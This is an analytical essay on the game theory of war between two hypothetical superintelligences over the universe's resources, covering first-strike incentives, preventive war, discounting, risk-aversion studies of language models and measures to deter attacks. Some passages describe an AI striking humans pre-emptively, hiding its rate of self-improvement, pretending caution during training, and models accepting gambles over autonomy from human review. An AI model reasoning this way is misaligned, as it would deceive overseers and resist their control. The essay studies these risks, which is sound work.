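For example, let *V* be 10, *I* be 1, and the chance of a safe system be 80 percent. If the catastrophe is a loss of 100, the leader's expected payoff is −13 and the follower's is −20. If it is a loss of 1,000, the payoffs are −193 and −200. Leading is better by 7 in both cases, although both rivals would have been better off if neither had deployed a system. Tan calls the conditions under which rivals race despite an expected loss the "suicide region", and shows that it grows as the catastrophe gets worse.

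Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where a country that doesn't attack avoids the catastrophe, at least while its rival holds back too. The possible disaster therefore counts only against attacking, so a worse disaster makes a first strike less attractive. In the AGI race, Tan assumes that the loser can't retaliate. Fearon's chapter gives a reason to doubt this, because a country with well-hidden nuclear weapons might still be able to strike back at a rival with far better AI.

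Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a different conclusion. In their model, two countries each choose between normal and accelerated development, and the shared catastrophe can happen only if at least one of them accelerates. Suppose being first is worth 100, being second is worth 20, and accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 70 percent. Accelerating alone then gains it 16, before subtracting the expected loss from the catastrophe. If that loss is 10, each country accelerates whatever the other does. If it is 30, neither gains by accelerating while the other holds back, so mutual restraint is stable.

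Restraint is stable in that case but not guaranteed. If one country expects the other to accelerate, it loses 30 to the catastrophe whatever it does, so it should accelerate too. Tan found the same cancellation. Tan attributes the difference to timing. Abraham and colleagues study countries deciding whether to start a race, whereas Tan's rivals are already in one and assume each other will accelerate.

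Other work suggests that restraint may be possible. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side would cooperate if it could count on the other to do the same. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that accumulating existential risks could create conditions for cooperation.

Which result applies to A and B depends on how likely A thinks B is to attack. Suppose the first striker wins 60 percent of the wars that leave a survivor, and A can always strike first. The table shows the probability of an attack by B above which A should strike.

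| Chance that neither survives | Value of striking first | Value if B strikes first | A should strike if B's chance of attacking is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.48 | 0.32 | 11% |
| 30% | 0.42 | 0.28 | 36% |
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.20 | 67% |
| 90% | 0.06 | 0.04 | 96% |

A higher risk of mutual elimination makes A more willing to wait, as in the model of Abraham and colleagues. But if A is sure that B is about to attack, it faces the same risk whether it strikes or waits, and should strike first even in the bottom row, as in Tan's model.

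### Mistakes that change the answer

A resource-linear agent with a peaceful share of one half has exactly one half to lose, so total loss is finitely bad for it, even when that share contains billions of galaxies. Peace also carries some chance of total loss, perhaps one in a billion. If total loss were infinitely bad, that chance would be as bad as a 40 percent chance, and the agent would have no way to choose between them.

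The opposite mistake is to treat peace as safe. If there is a 20 percent chance that B or some third party will take everything from A during peace, an agreed half is worth only 0.4. An attack with a 45 percent chance of success is then worth more, at 0.45. The comparison should count only dangers that a war would remove. If A faces a 20 percent chance of losing everything to an alien civilisation whether or not it fights B, both options lose a fifth of their value and their ranking doesn't change.

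Counting the rival's gain as one's own loss also gives the wrong answer. A resource-linear agent wants galaxies for itself and doesn't mind who owns the rest. In the row above with a 30 percent chance of mutual elimination, striking first gives A 0.42 on average, so A prefers a secure half. An agent that cared only about its lead over B would value an equal split at zero and an attack at 0.42 − 0.28 = 0.14, so it would attack. It would do so at any chance of mutual elimination below 100 percent.

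## Decide whether a growing rival makes an early attack pay

Whether to strike or wait depends partly on whether the odds of winning are changing. Suppose A and B are equally strong today and have agreed to take half the universe each, but B's industry is growing faster. In ten years, A's chance of winning a war will have fallen from 50 to 30 percent, so if A is ever going to fight, it should do so now.

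A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from growing stronger, whereas a pre-emptive attack is meant to forestall an attack that seems imminent. A could have a reason to attack preventively even if it were sure that B would never attack, because it might expect a stronger B to demand a larger share and get it.

### Why B can't bind itself

B wants A to wait, so it would promise today to keep to the equal split. But B will face the choice again in ten years, when breaking the promise could gain it a fifth of the universe. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) shows that being unable to trust such a promise can cause a war even if both sides know everything about each other. One of Powell's examples is Britain before the Second World War. As the British government became surer of Hitler's aims, war became more likely, because he wanted more than it would concede. Two superintelligences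 that could read each other's goals might avoid a war caused by false suspicion, but A would still know that B was going to be stronger.

Patell and Guest (2026) ask in *Demonstrating Restraint* whether the United States could reassure its rivals if AI were about to give it overwhelming power. A state that breaks its word normally has to worry about how others will treat it later, but one that has grown far more powerful than all the others can ignore their reactions.

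Large sacrifices don't solve the problem either. Suppose B scrapped a tenth of its factories to show goodwill. If B planned to take everything, it would scrap them too, since it would gain even more than a peaceful B if A held off. B might also be sincere today but change its mind once it had the power, or build a successor with different intentions.

### How large a shift leads to war

Let *d* again be the fraction of the prize that a war destroys. If A attacks now, with a 50 percent chance of winning, it can expect 0.5 × (1 − *d*). If it waits, B will later be able to get 0.7 × (1 − *d*) by force and won't accept less. The most that A can then keep is

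1 − 0.7 × (1 − *d*) = 0.3 + 0.7*d*.

Attacking now is better if 0.5 × (1 − *d*) is more than this, which is true whenever *d* is less than one sixth. In general, if A's chance of winning will fall by *D*, no promise that B can keep will satisfy A when

*D* × (1 − *d*) > *d*.

This has the same form as the condition for first-strike advantages, and Powell argues that the two problems are closely related. A side that does not attack gives its rival the chance to strike first, which is itself a sudden shift of power.

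A war between governments could easily destroy a sixth of what they were fighting over. The winner of a ten-year war between A and B would lose only 2 parts in a billion of the reachable galaxies, so almost any expected decline would be reason enough for A to attack.

The risk of mutual elimination could deter A from attacking, because it could make *d* large. Ignoring the tiny loss from delay, *d* is then the chance that neither side survives. Peace saves that fraction of the universe on average. The threshold is one sixth only if A gets the whole saving, and B will be the stronger side by then and may not allow that.

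| Who gets what peace saves | Chance of mutual elimination above which A should wait |
|---|---|
| A gets all of it | 17% |
| A and B share it equally | 29% |
| B gets all of it | none is high enough |

In the bottom row, B offers A only what A could expect from a later war. A has a 30 percent chance of winning that war, compared with 50 percent in an early war. The risk of mutual elimination is the same in both, so A always does better by fighting early.

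Powell's argument requires the shift to be fast as well as large. In the model, the two sides divide an income in every period, and the rising side can delay an attack by giving the declining side all of its current income. If the shift is slow, or the declining side cares mainly about the near future, this may prevent a war. But A and B have almost no income to divide until they reach the galaxies, which will take millions or billions of years. A shift that takes a century is therefore about as bad for A as one that happens overnight, if it finishes before A is safe.

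B could try to give A something tangible instead of a promise, such as some of its factories. If this kept their strengths equal, A would have no reason to attack. But concessions can also cause wars when the thing conceded is a source of power. In a model of Fearon's that Powell discusses, one side keeps giving up a little territory and never prefers to fight, because each concession weakens it only slightly. Powell shows that war can still start if one piece of territory, such as a mountain pass, changes the odds abruptly. The jump in the odds has to be roughly as large as *d*, the fraction of the prize that war would destroy, and Powell considers this fairly implausible for states. For A and B, the jump would need to be only a few parts in a billion, so control of a single launch site could be enough.

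### When a launch provokes an attack

The largest shift of power might come when one side leaves Earth. Once B has sent copies of itself towards other stars, A can no longer eliminate it by winning on Earth.

Even one backup copy could strengthen B's bargaining position. Suppose A and B are equally likely to win a war on Earth, and B is about to send a copy out of A's reach. If B then lost the war, the copy could still claim a fifth of the universe. After the launch, A's expected share from a war would be 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and B's would be 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. B could then demand a larger share without adding weapons, so A has a reason to attack before the launch.

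In this case, A does better by attacking before the launch unless a war is certain to eliminate both sides. If a war has a 10 percent chance of destroying everything both sides have on Earth, an attack before the launch is worth 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 to A. After the launch, B's copy would inherit the whole universe if neither side survived on Earth. B could then expect 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.64 from a war, which leaves A at most 0.36.

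A full fleet would give A a stronger reason to attack. If B could send probes to nearly every reachable galaxy, and A couldn't follow within weeks, A's share might fall from a half to almost nothing. An attack would then be worthwhile even if it had only a 5 percent chance of stopping the launch and winning A everything.

But A has to see the launch coming and be able to stop it. In Armstrong and Sandberg's example, taking Mercury apart takes decades, but launching the fleet takes only hours. A would have years of warning during construction but very little time afterwards, so the danger of war might be greatest long before any probe left. If B could build and launch in secret, A would have nothing to react to, but if A knew B could do this, it might attack on suspicion.

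B's launch would also matter less if its probes were slow enough for A to overtake them with faster ones, or if A could launch an equal fleet at almost the same time.

If both sides send out backup copies at the same time, neither gets stronger relative to the other. Suppose the first to strike on Earth wins 60 percent of the time, and the loser's copy would still claim a fifth of the universe. The side that strikes first has an expected share of 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56, and the other side has 0.44. The gap is 12 percentage points, down from 20 without the backups. But if one side's copies leave a year earlier, the other side's position worsens during that year, while an attack could still stop some of the launches.

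### Why caring about the future can cause war

In Powell's example of preventive war, one side is in decline. *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2000) gives a reason for war that doesn't depend on decline or on either side misjudging the other. A side that does better than its opponent today will also do better tomorrow, so the rewards of winning compound. If the two sides settle, they avoid the damage of a war but give up the chance of a permanent advantage. The more they care about the future, the more that chance is worth to them.

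McBride and Skaperdas (2005), in *Explaining Conflict in Low-Income Countries*, develop the idea in a model with an endless series of rounds. Each round works like this:

1. Both sides pay for arms, because neither can trust the other to disarm.
2. They either divide the round's income or fight over it.
3. If they fight, the war destroys part of that round's income, and the winner takes the rest.
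4. The loser is out for good. The winner gets all later income and no longer needs arms.

Let *e* be what the two sides together spend on arms in each round, *L* the income that a war destroys, and *δ* the value of a unit of income in the next round compared with one now. If they keep the peace, they have to go on paying for arms in every later round, which is worth *eδ* / (1 − *δ*) today. A war costs them *L* once. They fight when

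*eδ* / (1 − *δ*) > *L*.

For instance, suppose they spend 60 on arms each round and a war would destroy 30. They keep the peace if *δ* is below one third and fight if it is above. At *δ* = 0.9, future arms spending has a present value of 540, which is 18 times what the war would destroy.

When the two sides can choose how much to spend on arms, patience also makes them spend more. If a war destroys half of one round's income, raising *δ* from 0.9 to 0.95 roughly doubles what the winner can expect to get, and spending on arms rises in proportion. Peace is more likely if eliminating an opponent takes several victories, because each battle adds to the damage, but McBride and Skaperdas find that peace is still not guaranteed.

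For superintelligences, the resources used for arms on Earth would be as negligible as the physical damage. Arms would matter if A and B had to guard their galaxies against each other forever. Countries spent about 2.5 percent of their income on their armed forces in 2007. If A and B each had to spend the same percentage of their resources, an equal split would be worth 0.4875 to each of them, while a war with even odds and no risk of mutual elimination would be worth almost exactly 0.5. Both would therefore prefer war unless it had at least a 2.5 percent chance of eliminating both, even though neither is growing faster or gains by striking first.

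This may overstate the incentive. If Millidge's analysis of war between galaxies is right, defence could take very few resources. The winner might also still need some defences against aliens or other rivals. But even if A and B lost only one millionth of their resources to a rival, that would be 500 times the loss from a ten-year war.

### Laboratory tests

McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, tested the argument on 72 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. In each match, two students each chose once between "split" and "flip". Each round had 100 points at stake, each player gave up 30 for the equivalent of arms, and a conflict destroyed 30.

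If both chose split, each earned 20 points in that round and any later ones. If either chose flip, the computer picked a winner at random. The winner earned 40 points in the first round and 100 in every later round, while the loser lost 30 points in the first round and got nothing after that. The students knew the chance that the match would continue after each round.

| Chance of another round | Average points from peace | Average points from conflict | Choices of conflict |
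|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% |
| 50% | 40 | 55 | 63% |
| 75% | 80 | 155 | 66% |

Each row covers 384 choices. One flip was enough to start a conflict, so about half of the one-round matches ended peacefully, as did only about a tenth of the matches that could continue past the first round.

The large rise between the first two rows fits the theory, which puts the threshold at a one in three chance of another round. The small rise after that is not statistically significant, although conflict had become much more profitable. McBride and Skaperdas suggest that some students were avoiding risk, which a resource-linear agent would have no reason to do.

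The experiment shows that people respond to these incentives when experimenters set them up, but not how often real rivals face them. The students also had no option to keep the peace at first and attack later, so the experiment didn't test the timing of an attack.

In 2011, Tingley studied a case closer to Powell's, in which one player expected to gain bargaining strength. The players did not spend on arms, and they bargained through take-it-or-leave-it offers. Again, conflict was more likely when the players were more likely to keep interacting.

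*The Costs of Conflict* questions the student experiment's assumption that a war destroys the same amount however heavily the players are armed. In the paper's own model, the damage depends on the amount of arms, which makes cooperation more likely. For A and B, heavier weapons would encourage cooperation mainly if they raised the chance of mutual elimination.

### When patience keeps the peace

In the best-known result about repeated games, by contrast, patience favors cooperation. Suppose two players each get 3 points a round if they cooperate. If one cheats, it gets 5 points in that round, but the other then refuses to cooperate again and both get 1 point a round from then on. Cheating gains 2 points once and loses 2 points in every later round. A player who values the next round at least half as much as the current one should therefore cooperate. A more patient player has even more reason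 to, because the later losses matter more to it.

Experiments support this result too. McBride and Skaperdas note that people in an earlier experiment by Dal Bó cooperated more when they were more likely to meet again. Dal Bó's experiment used the same three probabilities of another round as McBride and Skaperdas's.

The two results differ because they rest on different assumptions about whether the victim survives. In the repeated game, the victim survives and can punish the cheater. An eliminated side can't punish anyone, as Fearon noted, so the cheater keeps its gains for as long as the game lasts, and a patient player has more reason to cheat.

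Both results could apply to A and B at different times. While each can still eliminate the other, their concern for the distant future gives them a reason to fight. Once both have dispersed, an attacker would face a surviving rival for billions of years, and the same concern could help keep the peace. Even then peace wouldn't be certain, because the repeated-game result shows only that patient players can cooperate.

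### States, AI and preventive sabotage

Similar reasoning appears in debates about governments racing to build superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two precedents from the nuclear age. Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to treat a bid for AI dominance in the same way, and call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A government that saw a rival pulling ahead would start with spying and then covert sabotage, such as degrading the training of an AI model. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on the cooling or power supply of data centres, and bomb them as a last resort. Burying the data centres would offer only limited protection. They estimate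 that construction would take three to five times as long and that the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars, while insiders and hackers could still do damage.

Sabotage of this kind is a preventive attack that stops short of elimination. If A could reliably slow B's growth without starting a war, A would keep its half of the universe and avoid the risk of mutual elimination.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, doubts that MAIM describes what governments would do. The argument has three steps, which Delaney applies to the United States and China:

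- China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence (70 percent likely).
- In that case, China carries out attacks that delay American AI development by at least six months (60 percent).
- The United States then backs down instead of risking a world war (60 percent).

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25 percent. Delaney acknowledges that the steps are not fully independent, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to hit back.

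One of Delaney's objections is that there may never be an obvious moment to attack an AI project, because it grows gradually, whereas a nuclear strike is a single event. A superintelligence in A's position would have the same difficulty judging when B's growth had gone too far. Delaney replies that a rival could start with small attacks and make its limits clear as it went along.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) also gives reasons to doubt that states would start a preventive war over AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and cyberattacks may not be enough to stop a rival's programme. It is also hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. But according to the paper, either might take the risk if a rival's AI were clearly improving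 itself very quickly, much as the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis.

Better defences could make a war between states more likely. *Against racing to AGI (2025)*, an earlier paper by Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, warns that sabotage may become harder as AI improves surveillance. If AI projects also became very resistant to cyberattack, governments could deter one another only by threatening missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable.

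Uncertainty may help restrain governments. Patell and Guest point out that a rival may doubt whether AI can give anyone overwhelming power, whether the United States will get it, and whether it would use it to threaten other countries' survival. If the rival thinks each of these is 50 percent likely, given the ones before it, it should put the chance of the worst outcome at 12.5 percent. A government might well prefer that risk to a nuclear war. But if A faced a 12.5 percent chance of losing its half of the universe, its expected loss would be about 6 percent of the universe, which is still millions of times the loss from a ten-year war.

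Humanity could also be the declining side. Rendall and colleagues argue that people could stop a hostile AI only before it reached superintelligence. People might then fear that the AI was about to gain the upper hand, and the AI might expect them to try to shut it down. Citing work by Simon Goldstein and others, they conclude that both sides might have a reason to strike first even if both preferred to cooperate.

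Powell's condition illustrates how strong people's reason to attack early could be. If they had a 90 percent chance of winning now and only a 10 percent chance later, no later deal could satisfy them unless the war would destroy at least 44 percent of what the two sides were fighting over. An AI that knew this would have a reason to hide how fast it was improving, and people who suspected it of doing so would have a reason to act sooner.

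## Check the assumptions about goals and time horizon

The analysis so far assumes that the agents are willing to wait billions of years, want the last galaxy as much as the first, and care about nothing on Earth. Most people fit none of these assumptions, and superintelligences might not either. Changing one assumption at a time shows which results depend on it.

### Impatience

Suppose an agent discounts the future by one millionth a year. The agent is extremely patient by human standards, since a reward loses half its value only if it is nearly 700,000 years away. Yet a ten-year delay reduces the value the agent places on the future by about 1 part in 100,000, which is 5,000 times the loss from cosmic expansion over the same ten years.

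The same discount rate makes distant galaxies nearly worthless to the agent, leaving little at stake beyond the Milky Way and a few neighbours. At light speed, the agent would reach Andromeda in 2.5 million years, so it would value Andromeda at 8 percent of a similar galaxy it could have today. It would value a galaxy a billion light years away at less than one part in 10⁴³⁴. If galaxies were evenly spread, all those beyond the Local Group would together be worth less than 3 percent of one galaxy today. To value a galaxy it would take 30 billion years to reach at even half the value of one it could have today, an agent would need a discount rate below about one part in 43 billion a year.

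If a superintelligence discounts the future at 1 percent a year, a ten-year delay reduces the value of the prize by about 10 percent, and most of that value lies within 500 light years. The table includes these losses in the earlier condition for a peaceful split.

| Discount rate per year | Loss from a ten-year delay | Largest first-strike advantage that leaves a split |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 parts in a billion | 2 parts in a billion |
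| One millionth | 1 part in 100,000 | 0.001 percentage points |
| 0.1% | 1% | 1 percentage point |
| 1% | 10% | 10 percentage points |
| 5% | 39% | 63 percentage points |

Only an agent with almost perfect patience would lose almost nothing by going to war. But an agent with a discount rate of 0.1 percent would still lose little enough to start a war over a fairly small first-strike advantage. Delay becomes a real deterrent at about the discount rates people use for investments.

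Impatience also reduces the delay an agent should accept to avoid elimination. Without discounting, cutting the risk of elimination by one percentage point is worth tens of millions of years of delay. At a discount rate of one millionth a year, it is worth about 10,000 years, and at 1 percent a year, only one year.

### Diminishing returns

An agent might also value extra galaxies less as it gets more of them. In a simple model, a share *x* of the universe is worth *x*ᵃ, where *a* = 1 is the resource-linear case and a smaller *a* means the agent is easier to satisfy. The whole universe is always worth 1, so an attack that wins either everything or nothing beats a safe share *x* only if its chance of success is above *x*ᵃ.

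| Safe share | *a* = 1 | *a* = 0.5 | *a* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 71% | 93% |
| 10% | 10% | 32% | 79% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

If *a* is 0.1, half the universe is worth 93 percent as much as all of it. An attacker would risk that 93 percent to gain the other 7.

Even a slight departure from proportion makes peace much easier. If *a* is 0.99 for both sides, an equal split holds until the first striker's chance of winning passes 50.35 percent. That allows a first-strike advantage of 0.7 percentage points, over three million times what resource-linear agents could tolerate in a ten-year war. The extreme fragility of peace between A and B therefore depends on their being almost exactly resource-linear.

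One easily satisfied agent may be enough to prevent war. Suppose each side wins 60 percent of the time when it strikes first. If B is resource-linear, it needs at least 60 percent of the universe to keep the peace. If A has an *a* of 0.1, it needs only 0.6 percent, so any split that gives A between 0.6 and 40 percent will satisfy both.

But A's modest wants don't stop B from breaking the deal later. Suppose both sides have an *a* of 0.5, and A's chance of winning will fall from 50 to 30 percent, as in the earlier preventive-attack example. A would wait if it could count on keeping 25 percent of the universe. B would accept that now, but once B is stronger, it can offer A as little as 9 percent. If A expects the lower offer, it still does better by attacking now.

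Fear can also lead a satisfied agent to attack, because it has a great deal to lose. In the earlier example of fear between rivals, a resource-linear A struck first if it thought B was more than 20 percent likely to attack. With an *a* of 0.1, the threshold rises to 71 percent. This is much safer, but above that threshold A still attacks, even though it hardly wants B's galaxies.

### Doubt, drift and goals on Earth

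An agent may doubt that it can ever use distant galaxies, because probes might fail or other civilisations might already own them. If the agent is resource-linear, this doubt changes little. A one-in-a-million chance of getting 20 billion galaxies is worth 20,000 galaxies on average, far more than everything nearby.

The result holds even if the agent is sure it will never leave the solar system. The Sun should shine for about another five billion years, so a ten-year delay wastes about 2 parts in a billion of its remaining light, by coincidence about the same fraction as before. Physical damage becomes serious only for an agent that expects to stay on Earth.

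Goals can also drift. If each probe has a one-in-a-million chance each year of ending up with different goals, the agent should discount distant galaxies just as the impatient agent does. Drift after launch doesn't favour war or peace if it reduces the value of victory and of a peaceful share by the same proportion, but drift while the survivor of a war is still rebuilding counts against war.

Caring about something on Earth is a stronger reason for restraint. Suppose a tenth of what A values is the survival of a particular country, which a war would certainly destroy, and the rest is its share of the universe. Peace with half the universe is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 to A. An attack with a 60 percent chance of winning everything is worth 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, so A keeps the peace. If A cared only about its share of the universe, it would attack. But if A thought B was about to destroy the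 country, its concern for the country would give it a reason to strike first.

This works only if the country makes up a fixed part of what A values, rather than just adding a few more people to a total that includes other galaxies.

### How present AI systems treat risk

Nobody can measure the goals of a superintelligence that doesn't exist, but researchers have tested how current language models choose between gambles. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models either a sure amount of money or a gamble with even odds of paying half or one and a half times its average. They varied the sure amount to find where each model switched, which showed how much of the average it would give up to avoid the risk.

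| Model | Given up when the average is $10 | Given up when the average is $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | about 8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | about 15% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 5% | about 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | about 10% | about 24% |

Two smaller models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4 percent of risk neutrality at every scale.

Giving up 8 percent on this gamble corresponds to an *a* of about 0.4. An agent with that value would need a 76 percent chance of winning to risk half the universe. The other three models in the table were more cautious at $10 million than an agent with any positive *a* would be. But no single value of *a* fits any of these models, because their caution grew with the stakes, so extending the numbers from $10 million to 20 billion galaxies would be a guess.

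The study's other results are less reassuring. When the prizes were tokens with no use outside the game, most of the newest models chose almost exactly according to the average payoff. Older models usually worked out the average too, but more often chose against it because of details of the situation. In one scenario, the prize was the number of decisions out of 100 that an AI could make without human review. Claude Opus 5 preferred a guaranteed 14 to an even chance of 80 or 10, and explained that it didn't value independence for its own sake. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol turned down a guaranteed 34 for the same gamble, because its average was 45.

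That is the kind of reasoning a resource-linear agent would use, but it is weak evidence that the models want autonomy or resources, because a model may treat the question as arithmetic. Mikaelson and colleagues also tested only lotteries with even odds, and couldn't tell whether a cautious model disliked risk or valued additional money less. They warn that answers about lotteries may not predict how a model acts as an agent.

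Different tests give different results. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between investments described by their expected return and variability, answering with a single letter. All twelve were risk-averse, and the most cautious penalised risk nearly four times as heavily as the least cautious. Most of the models were older, and they couldn't reason before answering. The investment setting may also have affected the results, since an investment scenario was the one most likely to make Mikaelson's models cautious. Training data contains far more advice about prudent investing than about dividing up galaxies.

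Adding a third investment that was plainly worse than one of the original two could also change how strongly a model preferred one of those two, even though it shouldn't matter. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) found that most models favoured equal splits when dividing money with someone else, which a resource-linear agent would never choose. Rewording the task or adjusting the models' internal activity made them more selfish.

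Training seems to explain some of the caution. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, studied 50 models and found that training them to be helpful, harmless and honest made them more risk-averse. A 10 percent rise in a model's ethics score went with a 2 to 8 percent fall in its appetite for risk. Some 2026 models have near-neutral scores, so this caution may not last as models improve.

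A threat to an agent's survival can also change its attitude to risk. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) finds that agents that are shut down when their resources run out can become either more or less willing to gamble. A and B would face this kind of threat, which a hypothetical question about money doesn't reproduce.

### How they treat time

Tests of patience usually offer a choice between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. *EconEvals* (2025) offers $100 today against various sums after one month, six months, one year or five years, and works out the annual interest rate implied by a model's choices. Even five years is far too short to distinguish an agent that would fight for distant galaxies from one that would ignore them, because a discount rate of one millionth a year changes the present value of $100 due in five years by only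 a twentieth of a cent.

In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) fitted small models' choices with a hyperbolic curve that psychologists often use for people. On this curve, a reward after *t* days is worth 1 / (1 + *kt*) of the same reward today. The models had a *k* below 0.005, compared with about 0.013 for people, so a reward loses half its value after more than 200 days for the models and about 77 days for people.

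The shape of this curve would matter more than the rate. An exponential discounter removes the same fraction of value every year, but a hyperbolic one removes a smaller fraction each year. For a galaxy that is 30 billion years away, ten more years reduce its hyperbolic value by only about 3 parts in 10 billion. Even with *k* at 0.005, all 20 billion galaxies at that distance would together be worth about a third of one galaxy available today, or tens of billions of Suns. An agent could be impatient about next month and still lose almost no value, by its own measure, from a ten-year war. But it might not stick to such a plan, because hyperbolic discounters tend to change their minds when an early reward is close.

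Extrapolating a discount curve from months to billions of years is a thought experiment, and the models' choices don't reliably fit even the short part of the curve. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most models' choices didn't fit any consistent pattern of discounting. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also gave a small model a deadline of one to five years and offered it $20,000 in six months or a larger sum in ten years. The model chose the larger sum about half the time, even though it would arrive too late to be of use. Of 30 models, only some of the leading commercial ones avoided this mistake at least 95 percent of the time.

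Some answers may not express a preference. In an example from *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model chose between 20 cents in four weeks and smaller sums sooner. When asked why, it replied that it had no use for money and had estimated what a typical impatient human would do. Models' explanations of their own behaviour are unreliable, but this one is plausible. If it is correct, the test measured the model's knowledge of people.

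### Training for risk aversion

Developers might not have to accept whatever preferences their AIs happen to get. *Risk-Averse AIs* proposes training them towards a particular formula, in which the value of wealth *w* is

1 − e^(−α*w*),

with α setting the degree of caution. The value rises towards a ceiling of 1 and never passes it. If α is 0.01 per dollar, $394 already gives the AI 98 percent of the value of owning the universe. It would therefore take a 51 percent chance of $394 over a 50 percent chance of everything. If it were 10,000 times less cautious, the sum would be $3.94 million, which is still nothing compared with a galaxy.

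The proposal is meant for deals in which humans compensate a misaligned AI for not rebelling. Applied to A and B, it would make them care almost entirely about keeping some resources and hardly at all about how many. A would then attack only if it were more likely to win than to keep its small share in peace. Between evenly matched rivals, that should usually favour peace. But if A had a 95 percent chance of winning and only a 90 percent chance of surviving in peace, it would attack. The paper acknowledges the same limit for an AI that is nearly certain it could overthrow humanity.

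More caution isn't always better, because an AI with a much higher α might steal $10 with near certainty rather than earn $394 with a 51 percent chance. An AI that already wants the universe might also pretend to be cautious in training and stop pretending later. The paper argues that an AI that really had cautious preferences would have little reason to abandon them, since they are consistent and nobody could exploit them through a series of bad bets.

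Early experiments show that training can change models' choices, but not reliably enough. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2026) reports training a small model on gambles with prizes of up to $100, then testing it on prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. Before training, the model chose the safer option, labelled "Cooperate", about 2 percent of the time. The best methods raised this to around 70 percent. A 30 percent failure rate would be far too high for a one-time decision with the universe at stake. The test was also a written question, so it doesn't show what a model would do if it had a real chance to seize power.

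Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried describing a cautious character instead of training models on gambles. They wrote statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", gave them to one copy of a model, and trained a second copy to respond as the first did. They did this with four models of 9 to 31 billion parameters. When they changed the question format, the two Qwen models made the intended choice 90 and 95 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 57 percent for models trained directly on gambles. On the two Gemma models, the older methods did as well or better, and the largest model became too cautious when the choice was close.

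As a side effect, the training made all four models more inclined to prefer immediate rewards. If this preference carried over to a superintelligence, it would lose more from delay and find an early war less attractive. But the threat of later punishment would also do less to keep the peace once both sides had dispersed.

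## Lower the incentive to strike first

Unlike training agents to be cautious, the measures in this section leave the agents' goals alone and make an attack less profitable. Neither A nor B will accept a smaller share in peace than it could expect from striking first. By Fearon's condition, a peaceful split therefore exists only if those two expected shares add up to no more than 1. A measure helps if it lowers these shares or stops them from rising later. The chances and shares in the examples below are again invented.

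### Forces that survive an attack

Second-strike capability deters an attack by raising the chance that both sides are eliminated. If A would win 60 percent of the time by striking first, striking is no better for A than an equal split once B's surviving forces have a one in six chance of eliminating A in return.

But any war that still happens will be worse, and building these forces could also start one. A rocket that can take a copy of B to the asteroid belt can also take a weapon there, and A may not be able to tell which it is carrying. In the earlier example of fear between rivals, A struck first if it thought B was more than 20 percent likely to attack. If A sees a 25 percent chance that B's launches are preparations for war, it will strike, even if B is only making backups.

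### Leaving Earth together

If A and B launch backup copies at the same moment, there is never a period when only one side's copies are safe. They could put both sets of copies on the same spacecraft, so that A couldn't shoot down B's copies without destroying its own. Both sides could search the cargo for weapons before launch. They would have to search the computers as well, because a hidden fault that disabled only B's copies would leave A in sole control of the spacecraft.

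Joint dispersal stops either side from getting ahead, but it can also remove a deterrent. Suppose 20 percent of wars on Earth leave no survivor, and the first striker wins 60 percent of the rest. Without backups, striking first is worth 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, so an equal split holds. Now suppose each side has a backup in space that can still claim a fifth of the universe if its side loses on Earth. If neither side survives on Earth, the two backups divide the universe equally. Striking first is then worth

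0.8 × (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.548,

which is more than half. Each agent is safer than before, but a war can no longer cost them both everything, and that was what kept the peace. Almost any first-strike advantage now makes an attack worthwhile, unless the loser's copies can claim as much as the winner's.

A referee on each spacecraft could equalise those claims. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes that every probe leaving the solar system carry a superintelligence that enforces a few universal rules. It would keep control of the probe's colony and let no new probe leave without a copy of itself. It would also stop settlers from seizing other people's star systems or building weapons that could destroy the universe. The proposal covers settlers in general, but A and B could use such a referee to guarantee each side half of the galaxies whatever happened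 on Earth, so A would gain almost nothing by eliminating B there.

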